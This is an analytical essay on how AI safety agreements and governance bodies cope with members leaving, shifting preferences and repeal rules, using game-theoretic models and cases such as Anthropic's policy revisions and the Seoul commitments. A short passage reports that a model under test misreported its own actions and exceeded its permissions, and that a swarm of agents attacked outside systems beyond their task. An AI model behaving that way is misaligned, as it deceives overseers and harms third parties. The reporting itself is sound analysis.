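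If next year counts β times as much as this year, the reform is worth 8 + 2β/(1 − β) to the governments, and refusing it is worth 5/(1 − β). They will refuse whenever β is greater than one half. Both sides lose, since the developers would also have preferred the limited vote to none. A credible guarantee against the second step, such as letting the governments keep a veto over any further change in the voting rules, would solve the problem. Both sides would prefer this to the present arrangement, even though it limits what the developers can gain later.

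### Requiring consent before members move

A body might try to prevent a chain of departures by requiring the group's consent before anyone leaves. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) tests a related rule in simulations of people writing a text together. Each simulated member has an ideal text and starts alone. A mediator repeatedly proposes a compromise to two groups, and members can move to a new group that supports it. The process ends when one group contains a majority.

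Under a rule called *coalition discipline*, members may leave a group for the compromise only if enough of the group approves the proposal. Those who approved then move, and the others stay. The simulations used between 10 and 1,000 members, and a language model wrote the texts, which were single sentences about global warming.

When members strictly followed their preferences, some runs with discipline had still not finished after 10,000 rounds, while all the runs without it finished. But with discipline, the final compromise was on average closer to the ideal texts of the members that supported it.

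The simulated members' preferences depend only on the text, not on who else is in their group, so the experiment could not produce a chain of departures like the one among the five developers. A consent requirement would in principle prevent the developers' departures. If A needed a majority's permission to leave, the other four would have good reason to refuse, and B and C would then stay too.

However, A would remain subject to a rule it considers worse than leaving, and existing AI bodies have little power to hold a member against its will. A notice period would be more realistic, and it would give the others time to offer A a milder rule or find a replacement before B and C had to decide.

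### Developers still care after they leave

The assumption that members stop caring about the body once they leave is doubtful for AI. A developer that leaves a testing agreement still competes with the members and still suffers if a member's model causes a serious accident. It may also have to meet the body's standards if its customers demand it.

Members who are about to leave can decide the vote for those who stay. Bergantiños and colleagues give an example in which five members choose between rules x and y, and two of them will leave whichever rule wins. Two of the three who will stay prefer x, but the third and both leavers prefer y, so y wins by three votes to two. After the two have left, x would win by two votes to one.

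If the members are AI developers, the two leavers might support a strict rule because it will slow down their competitors but not them. Restricted approval voting no longer guarantees consistency either, because it relies on leavers having no stake in the packages that exclude them. The body could suspend the vote of any member that has given notice, but a developer that kept its plans secret could still vote. The body could also let the remaining members vote again.

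Who wants to leave also depends on whether the body's decisions still affect former members. Suppose testing costs each of five developers 3 units a year, and each gains 2 units for every other developer that tests, because accidents become less likely. Each member of the full group gets 8 − 3 = 5. A developer that left would still benefit from the other four's tests, so it would get 8 by leaving and 5 by staying. Under the model's assumption that leavers get nothing, all five would stay and the exit set would be empty.

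Each developer is tempted to leave even if all the others stay, whereas in the original example B and C leave because A has left. The agreement is therefore not self-enforcing, since an agreement is self-enforcing only if no member can gain by leaving and no outsider can gain by joining.

The model fits better where a body's benefits go only to members. A company that left the Frontier Model Forum, for instance, might lose access to the threat information members share, and would have less reason to care how the others share it. But members of such a group might not always want it to grow, since each new member is another competitor with the same information. The opposite is more likely with a shared testing rule. Members usually want as many competitors as possible to follow the rule, but a company that leaves still benefits from it.

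Developers would also have to know one another's thresholds to work out the exit set, and they have reasons to hide their own. If B says it will leave unless all five stay, the others have more reason to make concessions to A. B could say this even if it would stay in a group of three. The body might then weaken a rule that four members would have kept.

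## What if the members stay but their preferences change?

A rule can lose its majority even if nobody joins or leaves. Members' preferences can change when a government loses an election, a company falls behind its competitors, or tests reveal unexpected dangers. The body can then be left with a rule that most of its members would no longer adopt.

Suppose five developers have adopted a testing rule by three votes to two, and each independently has a 10% chance of switching sides every quarter. The rule loses its majority if more supporters than opponents switch. The most likely way is for one supporter alone to switch, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 19.7%. Including the less likely combinations, the chance of losing the majority in the first quarter is 22%.

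| | After one quarter | At the end of at least one of four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule adopted 3–2 loses its majority | 22% | 56% |
| Rule adopted 3–2 faces four opponents | 2.3% | 16% |
| Rule adopted 5–0 loses its majority | 0.9% | 18% |

If repeal takes four votes instead of three, the rule is about ten times less likely to be repealed in the first quarter. Unanimous support at the start protects it even better for a while. But support that began at 5–0 may have slipped to 3–2 after a few quarters, and from then on the rule is as easy to overturn as any other narrow decision.

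Real developers don't switch independently. They see the same test results, compete for the same customers and answer to some of the same governments. If all supporters switch together, with the same 10% probability each quarter, and the opponents don't move, all three figures in the first column become 10%. The narrow majority is then safer than before, and the unanimous one is almost twelve times as likely to collapse. Requiring four votes for repeal adds no protection, because a high threshold only guards against members changing their minds separately. Even if a shared event accounts for only half of each member's 10%, the unanimous rule has about a 5% chance of losing its majority each quarter.

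Whether a body should reopen a decision also depends on why its members' preferences have changed. They may have new evidence about the risk, a different competitive position, or new owners or governments.

### New evidence about risk

Members adopt a safety rule because they think a danger is serious enough to justify the rule's burdens. If their estimate of the danger changes, so does the reason for the rule, so new evidence about the danger is the best reason to reopen a decision. Such evidence can also lead members to want a stricter rule.

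OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to launch the model in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company's testers saw more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to do more than it had permission to do. OpenAI was holding back a model that was also better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Still, it was applying a standard it already had, and it continued to refine the underlying model.

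Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also became more cautious that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that researchers could now use the extra time well.

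The main argument against reopening decisions when new evidence appears is that the evidence is often unclear and members usually assess it themselves. Anthropic (2026) gave biological weapons as an example. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish.

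A member can also have several reasons for changing its position and mention only the most respectable one. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but Anthropic first put the standard into effect that same month, and an outsider could not easily tell whether the analysis or the deadline for meeting the standard had prompted the change. A body should therefore be willing to reopen a decision in light of new evidence, but someone other than the member that stands to gain should assess that evidence.

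### A changed place in the competition

The case for reopening a decision when competition changes is that one developer's restraint may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Anthropic made this argument on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0 dropped a commitment in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

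According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also cited danger thresholds that had turned out to be ambiguous, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and the possibility that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

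Anthropic kept its existing protections. It promised to maintain its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worried that the company was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a report admitting to high risks would not warn governments as credibly as an actual pause would have. But they also pointed out that the old commitment was weaker than many people had thought. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Keeping the pause commitment would also have given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. On balance, Williams and Freund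 preferred that Anthropic state the commitment's limits honestly rather than make a promise it would not keep.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), an expert panel was harsher. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. It recommends that Anthropic reverse its change.

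The panel has a point, because a developer that accepts burdensome limits can expect to fall behind, and a commitment that lapses when that happens is not worth much. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, based on the group's tracking of company policies, reports a consistent pattern of commitments giving way when they conflict with releasing a model. A body should not reopen a decision just because a member has fallen behind. It has better reason to do so if the decision stated in advance which actions by competitors would justify a review, and if someone can check whether those actions have occurred.

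Anthropic's position shifted twice within seven months, towards fewer unilateral limits in February and towards a slower pace in September. Competition had not eased in between. But the September proposals did not restore the old commitment, and in November Amodei (2026) still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

### New owners and governments

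A new government can argue that voters chose it to change policy, and that its predecessor should not be able to bind it indefinitely. This argument is strongest for decisions that affect people's daily lives and weakest for promises that other countries relied on when they accepted limits of their own. This is why treaties bind states, not just the governments that signed them. If any member of a body of nine democracies could reopen the testing rule after an election, one of them would probably ask for a review every few months.

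New owners of a company have a weaker case than a new government for reopening a decision, because they bought a business that already had obligations, much as they would take on its debts. They can still change the company's preferences. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork to go public, and asked how investors eager for profits would react to a slowdown. A change of government or ownership should not automatically reopen a decision, but the new government or owners can propose repeal under the ordinary rules.

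The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its stated focus in December 2025 but kept the same ten members it had at its launch in November 2024. At a meeting in San Diego that month, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name on 9 December, described a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, and named Britain as coordinator. The trade publication MLex ran the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

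The official explanation for the renaming was that evaluation science has to keep pace with the technology. Politics may also have played a part. Britain and the United States had both removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier in 2025, the United States under a new administration. But the announcement did not give politics as a reason, so the renaming should not be attributed simply to an election.

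Because the Network's work is not binding, its new focus did not release any member from a duty. In a body with enforceable rules, a change of purpose could matter more than a change of members. A government that had accepted inspections to prevent accidents might find that the body now mainly compared test methods, without a vote on repealing any rule. The body could prevent this by requiring as many votes to change its stated purpose as to repeal its most important rule.

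### What became of the Seoul commitments

The largest set of shared promises among AI developers is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies had signed when the UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, and four more had joined by February 2025.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets out the main promises. Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what it will do if a model reaches them. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework. By November 2025, eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese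 signatories, had not published one.

The published frameworks differ on the most demanding promise, which is to halt deployment or development under certain conditions. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. One of those eight was Anthropic's, which the company replaced two months after the comparison.

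Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. They thought this might be natural in a field so much younger than industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The more serious problem was that many commitments were too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) concluded from the Future of Life Institute's index that by July 2026 the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

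The number of signatories grew while some promises became weaker. This was possible because every company writes its own thresholds and framework. A company that changes its mind can rewrite its framework without asking the other nineteen to amend the common text. A body that lets its members set the details of a shared rule should at least require them to notify the others before changing those details.

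### How one member's change spreads

If members' commitments depend on what their rivals do, one member's change can lead others to change too. This resembles the chain of departures among the five developers, except that everyone stays and the common standard changes.

Suppose five developers each test new models for eight weeks before release. One changes its testing period, and the other four adjust theirs in successive rounds.

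| Each of the other four matches | One developer cuts its tests to 4 weeks | One developer extends its tests to 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Its least strict rival | The others drop to 4 in the next round | The others stay at 8 |
| The average of its rivals | The others go to 7, 6.3, 5.7 and on towards 4 | The others go to 9, 9.8, 10.3 and on towards 12 |
| Its strictest rival | The others stay at 8 | The others rise to 12 in the next round |

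If each developer matches the average, all five end up close to four weeks of testing, although only one ever wanted less than eight. Matching the least strict rival is worse, because cuts spread immediately but improvements don't spread at all.

The appendix to Anthropic's 2026 policy contains three commitments of this kind:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
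- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

These commitments do not cover what seems the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The company then has no lead, and its competitors are not all safe. The second commitment is fragile because it depends on every competitor being safe. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, all four would have them only 41% of the time. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an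 appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Williams and Freund warned that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute later found four companies retreating. This finding fits the warning, but it doesn't show that one company's retreat caused another's, because all four faced much the same competition.

Stricter commitments can spread too. On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same promise. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal controls and independent audits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'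 Safety Accord*.

These promises are much less demanding than a pause, and the companies may not have kept them in full. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not providing the full access they had promised, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

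Calls for a pause are even more conditional. By the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had endorsed versions of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute noted that these would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. None of the companies had promised to pause first. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

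An unconditional minimum limits how far a decline can go. If each of the other four developers had promised at least six weeks of testing whatever its rivals did, one developer's cut to four weeks could have reduced their testing only to six. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing safeguards works this way. Reliable information also helps, because a developer that wrongly believes a rival has cut its testing could start the same decline.

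### Voting rules that expect preferences to change

David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia's *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (2013) treats a series of votes as a single planning problem. The state sₜ is the list of all members' rankings in period t. A policy π specifies which option to choose for every possible list of rankings. The choice gives the group a benefit r and also affects how likely each list of rankings is in the next period. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

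r(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ r(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ² r(s₂, π(s₂)) + …,

where γ, a number below one, is the weight of each period relative to the one before. The designer can also impose conditions from voting theory, such as always choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one.

A two-year example shows how much benefit can be lost under such a condition. Two of five developers now support a testing rule and three oppose it. If they keep the rule this year, there is an 80% chance that all five will support it next year, because practice makes testing cheaper. If they suspend it, the chance is 10%. If the five don't all come to support it, the split stays the same. In either case, they follow the majority next year. The benefit is the number of developers that get the outcome they want each year, added up over both years with equal weight.

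| This year's choice | Satisfied this year | Expected next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 2 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Suspend the rule | 3 | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2 | 6.2 |

Keeping the rule gives the higher total, but a body that must follow the majority every year has to suspend it. In practice, though, somebody has to estimate the 80% and the 10%, and supporters of any unpopular rule could say that its opponents will come to like it.

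Martin Lackner's *Perpetual Voting* (2020) deals with a different problem, in which the same members keep losing. Perpetual voting rules give more weight to members that have often lost earlier decisions. In one version, each member approves the options it likes, and its vote has a weight of 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of earlier decisions whose winning option it approved.

Suppose three of five members always want to spend the annual testing budget on biological risks, and two always want to spend it on cyberattacks. In the first year, biology wins 3 to 2. Its supporters' votes then count half, so cyberattacks win the second year 2 to 1.5. Over five years, biology wins three times and cyberattacks twice, in proportion to their numbers of supporters. Under simple majority voting, biology would win every year.

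This version has a loophole. After biology has won the first year, the majority could add two trivial questions on which everyone agrees, giving all five members two more wins. The three biology supporters' votes would then count a quarter each (0.75 in total) and the other two members' votes a third each (0.67 in total), so biology would win again. Lackner therefore proposed that uncontroversial decisions should not affect later ones, a requirement that some perpetual rules meet. Another of his requirements limits how long any member can go without a win.

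Perpetual voting suits recurring choices, such as which risks to study, where to meet or which projects to fund. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026), which Lackner co-wrote, identifies many points in AI development where a group could decide together, including the choice of training data and objectives. Perpetual voting suits a standing safety rule much less well. If two of five members always opposed a testing requirement, the method would suspend the requirement in two years out of five, whether or not the danger had changed.

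### How hard should repeal be?

Making repeal difficult stops a brief change of mind from ending a useful rule, but it can also keep an unwanted rule in force. In the example of five developers, if repeal requires four votes, there is a 20% chance that after one quarter most members oppose a rule they cannot remove.

Safety rules also go out of date. Anthropic originally tested its models comprehensively every three months, but in October 2024 it extended the interval to six because frequent tests were taking time its teams needed for better ones. It published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A company can revise its policy with its board's approval. An international body that needed two-thirds of its members to agree on every revision could hardly keep up, so it would do better to require a high threshold for changing the main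 duty and a simple majority for changing test methods.

A body could also make it easier to tighten a safety rule than to relax it. Developers can still release a model that the body wrongly delayed, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that it wrongly let them publish for download. In a body of five members, tightening the rule might take three votes and relaxing it four.

The drawback is that restrictions would tend to accumulate. A temporary majority of three could add a requirement that takes four votes to remove, and members that feared this might refuse to support even a mild rule at the start. Delaying a release has downsides too, since an unreleased model cannot help with medical research, and competitors outside the body may not wait. An expiry date on emergency restrictions would reduce this problem, because members that wanted to keep them would have to find a majority again.

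## Does a departure break a shared safety regime?

When a member leaves a safety agreement, it becomes a competitor that can do what the others have promised not to. The others may keep the rule or give it up, depending mainly on whether holding back is still worthwhile without the leaver. A member that thinks ahead will try to predict their choice before deciding whether to leave.

### When nobody gains by leaving

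A self-enforcing agreement is *internally stable*, meaning no member gains by leaving, and *externally stable*, meaning no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett studied such agreements in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) because no third party can enforce an environmental treaty. Nobody could easily enforce an agreement between AI developers in rival countries either.

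Suppose ten developers can each hold back their riskiest models. A developer that holds back gives up 3.5 but makes accidents less likely, which is worth 1 to every developer, including itself. If m developers hold back, each of them gets m − 3.5 and each of the others gets m. A developer that held back alone would lose 2.5 overall, so without an agreement nobody holds back and everyone gets zero.

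Developers first choose whether to join an agreement, and the members then decide together whether to hold back. Three members wouldn't hold back, because each would get −0.5 from doing so, but four would, because each would get 0.5.

| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three stop | No |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4, because the other four carry on | Yes |
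| 10 | 6.5 | 9, because the other nine carry on | Yes |

A group of four is therefore stable, because no member wants to leave and an outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4. Groups of two or fewer are also stable, but only because adding one member would not make holding back worthwhile.

The stable agreement achieves fairly little. Its four members get 2 between them and the six outsiders get 24, for a total of 26, compared with 65 if all ten developers held back. Every developer would also rather be an outsider, so they might never agree on which four have to join.

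Letting developers choose how much to hold back makes the result worse. Suppose that holding back by an amount x reduces a developer's own payoff by x²/2 and gives everyone, including that developer, a benefit of x. A developer on its own would choose x = 1, while each member of a group of m would choose x = m to maximise the group's joint payoff. A member then gains by leaving any group larger than three, however many developers there are. Barrett's two models are more general than these examples, but their results are similarly discouraging for agreements among large numbers of countries.

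### Keeping the decision removes the penalty for leaving

In the group of four, each member stays only because it expects the other three to stop following the rule if it leaves. If the four had promised to keep the rule whatever happened, a member would get 3 by leaving and only 0.5 by staying. The promise, though meant to protect the rule from departures, would give each member a reason to leave.

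Many bodies can repeal a rule, but not immediately. If the payoffs are yearly and members look ten years ahead, staying in the group of four is worth 5 in total. Leaving is worth 3 a year until the other three repeal the rule, and nothing after that, so a member gains by leaving if repeal takes more than 20 months. A high threshold for repeal protects a rule against brief changes of mind, but it can also encourage members to leave if it slows repeal down.

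In a group of ten, a quick repeal procedure would not deter anyone from leaving, because the other nine would not use it. After one member left, they would still get 5.5 each by holding back, and nothing if they stopped holding back. A threat to stop would keep everyone in the group if they believed it, but the nine would only lose by carrying it out. One of Barrett's models, in which countries deal with one another repeatedly, excludes such threats. It allows only *renegotiation-proof* punishments, which the countries would not agree to cancel when it was time to impose them.

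One departure would therefore end the agreement of four, even though no member wants to leave it. The agreement of ten would survive a departure, although all its members want to leave. If members can keep leaving one after another, six of the ten developers leave and the rule survives among the remaining four.

A body could avoid this if the other nine members kept holding back and penalized the leaver in some other way. The leaver gets 9 by leaving and 6.5 by staying, so the penalty has to take away at least 2.5, and the nine have to be willing to impose it.

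### Unequal members, uncertainty and catastrophe

The ten developers in the example are identical, know one another's payoffs and face a danger that rises steadily with each developer that doesn't hold back. Relaxing these assumptions changes which developers leave and how much damage their departure does.

Suppose one developer is so large that its restraint is worth 3 to everyone, at the same cost of 3.5. If it forms a group with three ordinary developers, their restraint gives everyone a benefit of 6, which leaves each member with 2.5 after the cost. If an ordinary developer leaves, the others continue their restraint, and the developer that left gets 5 at no cost. If the large developer leaves, the other three stop, and it gets zero. The ordinary developers therefore leave until only one remains with the large developer.

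Holding back may well cost a large developer more than it costs the others. If its cost were 7, it would have a net loss of 1 in this group of four and want to leave. The other three could afford to compensate it, since each gains 2.5 from the agreement. But their shareholders or voters might not accept paying their strongest competitor to be careful.

Uncertainty has opposite effects on small and large groups. In the original group of four, a member gains by leaving if it thinks the chance that the others would stop is below about 83%. It also gains by cheating in secret if the chance of being caught is below 83%. In the group of ten, a 28% chance that all the others would stop is enough to keep a member in. A large agreement might hold together partly because nobody is sure what would follow a departure.

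Catastrophic stakes can make the stable group smaller. If each developer's restraint is worth 2 to each developer instead of 1, two members gain enough from holding back together that a third member can leave without stopping them. The stable agreement then achieves only 20% of the possible total gain, down from 40%. This changes only when the benefit exceeds 3.5, because every developer would then hold back even without an agreement.

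One reckless developer may also be able to cause the whole disaster. In that case, holding back might bring everyone a benefit of 10 if all ten developers do it and nothing otherwise. Each developer then nets 6.5 by staying and zero by leaving, so full membership is stable. But the agreement is very fragile, because one developer that doesn't believe in the danger would remove everyone else's reason to hold back.

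### How much would the first defector gain?

Two AI governance proposals model the decision to leave or cheat more directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers security processors built into AI chips. These processors could let a state prove what its chips had been used for, or could stop the chips from running computations that break an agreed rule.

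In their model, two rival states have an agreement worth 1 to each. If either breaks it, the other follows and they race. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth zero. If the chance of catastrophe is c and the first defector's chance of winning is p, neither side gains by defecting as long as

W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

Aarne and Petrie think W = 1.5 and c = 10% are reasonable values. At those values, defecting is worthwhile only if the first defector has more than a 74% chance of winning.

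| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Defecting pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 1.5 | over 33% | Never |

(The last row follows from the inequality, which makes defection pointless whenever c is above 1 − 1/W. Aarne and Petrie give 1/W instead, which is correct only when W is 2.)

The result also depends on treating losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74% threshold would fall to 68%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a more realistic value for losing could make defection more tempting.

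Aarne and Petrie compare an agreement that only verifies what states do with one that builds the rules into the chips. The same tension arises here as in the group of four. Under verification, a state that detects a violation can abandon the limits at once, which keeps the defector's chance of winning close to one half. Built-in rules are harder to break, but if one side secretly finds a way around them, it builds a lead while its rival's chips remain locked. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable on the whole, although its collapse could start a very sudden race because both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips.

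The leading side has the weakest reason to join. If W is 1.5, a state with an 80% chance of winning would prefer to race unless the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. At a 10% chance of catastrophe, these would have to make the agreement worth at least 1.08 to the leader.

The model has only two players, so one side's departure always ends the agreement. It therefore leaves out the main problem in the ten-developer example, where a member can leave and still benefit from the others' restraint. The model fits an agreement between the United States and China better than one among many companies.

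*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes exclusion from a valuable service as the penalty. A voluntary body would match AI developers that could benefit from sharing computing power, data or discoveries. It would charge a fee for each deal, corresponding to the extra danger from faster progress, and spend the money on safety research. Developers that met through the body but later dealt with each other directly to avoid the fee would lose access to future matches.

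Suppose a developer expects one deal a year, gains 10 from each, and pays 2 as its share of the fee. Cheating saves it 2 once but loses it the net gain of 8 in every later year. If it values each year at 90% of the one before, those losses add up to 72, so it doesn't cheat. If it expects the race to be nearly over and values each year at only 10% of the one before, they add up to about 0.9, which is less than the 2 it saves, so it cheats. The penalty is therefore weakest at the end of a race, when cheating could be most dangerous.

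Members have less reason to hesitate over excluding a developer than over abandoning a safety rule, because exclusion leaves the others' safety research in place. The fee is a weaker point because it can exceed the value of a deal. If a deal worth 10 raises the chance of a catastrophe costing 20,000 by 0.1 percentage points, the fee should be 20, and nobody would make the deal. Kapelko assumes that large developers gain more from cooperation than they would pay in any reasonable fee.

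Kapelko also shows that the scheme fails if too much of the funded research speeds up AI development as a side effect. Arranging more deals would not fix this. If the body stopped following its own mandate, its members would need to leave together, but the deals would give each of them a reason to stay, so the problem would be too few departures.

### What happened when states left

Nobody has comparable data on AI agreements, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report 488 exits from older organisations since 1914, which they found mainly by searching news archives. Their article for the political science website Good Authority divides these into 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions up to 2022. The withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 of the 534 organisations in the data. Withdrawals have not become more common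 over the past 10 to 15 years.

About two-thirds of states' withdrawals from international organisations were attempts to negotiate a change, and about half of the states that withdrew later returned to the same organisation. By some counts, states carry out only a tenth of their threats to leave. The United States threatened in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, but stayed after obtaining lower costs. In the group of four developers, any member could also bargain by threatening to leave, since the other three would together give up as much as 1.5 to keep it.

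States are most likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from the other members' or when they are losing power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain that a declining state expects to have less bargaining power later, while a rising state can wait. By contrast, in Aarne and Petrie's model, the leader of an AI race has the most to gain by leaving. Both could be right, since a state that wants better terms has different reasons to leave from one that expects to win without any agreement.

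Most departures do not lead other members to leave, but those of powerful states sometimes do. The United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 1996, which removed a quarter of the organization's budget. Britain stayed then because UNIDO cut staff and restructured, but it left in 2012, and eight more countries, including France, Belgium and Denmark, followed by 2017. Reform can therefore keep other members from leaving, but not always permanently.

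In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 international organisations from 1909 to 2014. Of these, 136 died, meaning that they fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved their secretariat. The researchers used a survival model to estimate how a withdrawal in one year affected the risk of death in the next, allowing for differences such as size, region and purpose.

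| Who announced a withdrawal | Estimated effect on the risk of death |
|---|---|
| Any member | No clear effect |
| Several members | No clear effect |
| A founding member | About five times as high |
| An economically powerful member | Close to zero |

These results are less reassuring than they look. The estimate for withdrawals by any member is so imprecise that the organisation's risk of death could be anywhere from 60% lower to six times higher. The estimate for withdrawals by powerful members is implausibly extreme, which usually happens when a dataset contains no cases of the event, here a death in the year after such a withdrawal. Over longer periods, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member did die.

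Founders may also leave because an organization is already in decline. The United States and Brazil, two founders of the International Tin Council, did not renew their membership in 1982, when new technology had already reduced demand for tin. The council could not stop prices from collapsing in 1985, and it was dissolved in 1990. The International Bauxite Association ended after Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991.

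These commodity bodies resemble an AI safety agreement more closely than most organisations do. The tin council tried to support prices, but producers outside it undermined this by selling more. Developers outside a safety agreement could similarly take customers from its members. By contrast, when Poland, Cuba and Indonesia left the International Monetary Fund during the Cold War, they gained no comparable advantage over the members that stayed.

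*Between Crisis and Revival*, an article on regional organisations, finds that the changes following exits and threats to exit often make the organisation stronger. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organisations and found that the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of survival. Most AI bodies have few staff of their own, so they may be less resilient.

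Leaving can also damage a state's reputation. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that other states cooperate less with a country that has left, because they see it as going back on its commitments. This deterrent is useful for a safety regime because the remaining members can impose it without weakening their own rule.

In January 2026 the United States announced it would leave 66 international bodies. According to Good Authority, only six were formal organisations, but the country had never left more than two such organisations in a year. It will take years to gather the data needed to test the effects of these withdrawals.

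### Whales, warheads and emissions

Survival statistics only partly answer the question for a safety regime, because an organisation can outlast the rule it was meant to enforce. The data also exclude treaties without their own secretariat. Three agreements that limited what their members could do give a better idea of what happens to the rule itself.

The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. Canada left that year and Iceland left in 1992, though Iceland returned in 2002. Japan tried for decades to have the ban lifted and announced in December 2018 that it would leave. The commission kept the ban, and Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters in 2019. But it stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had been catching whales under a research exemption. Leaving ended Japan's legal duty to respect the ban but did not lead to unlimited whaling.

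The members that stayed had little reason to lift the ban, because most of them opposed whaling anyway. In the terms of the developer example, they gave up almost nothing by holding back. An AI agreement would be in this position only if its members had lost interest in whatever it prohibited.

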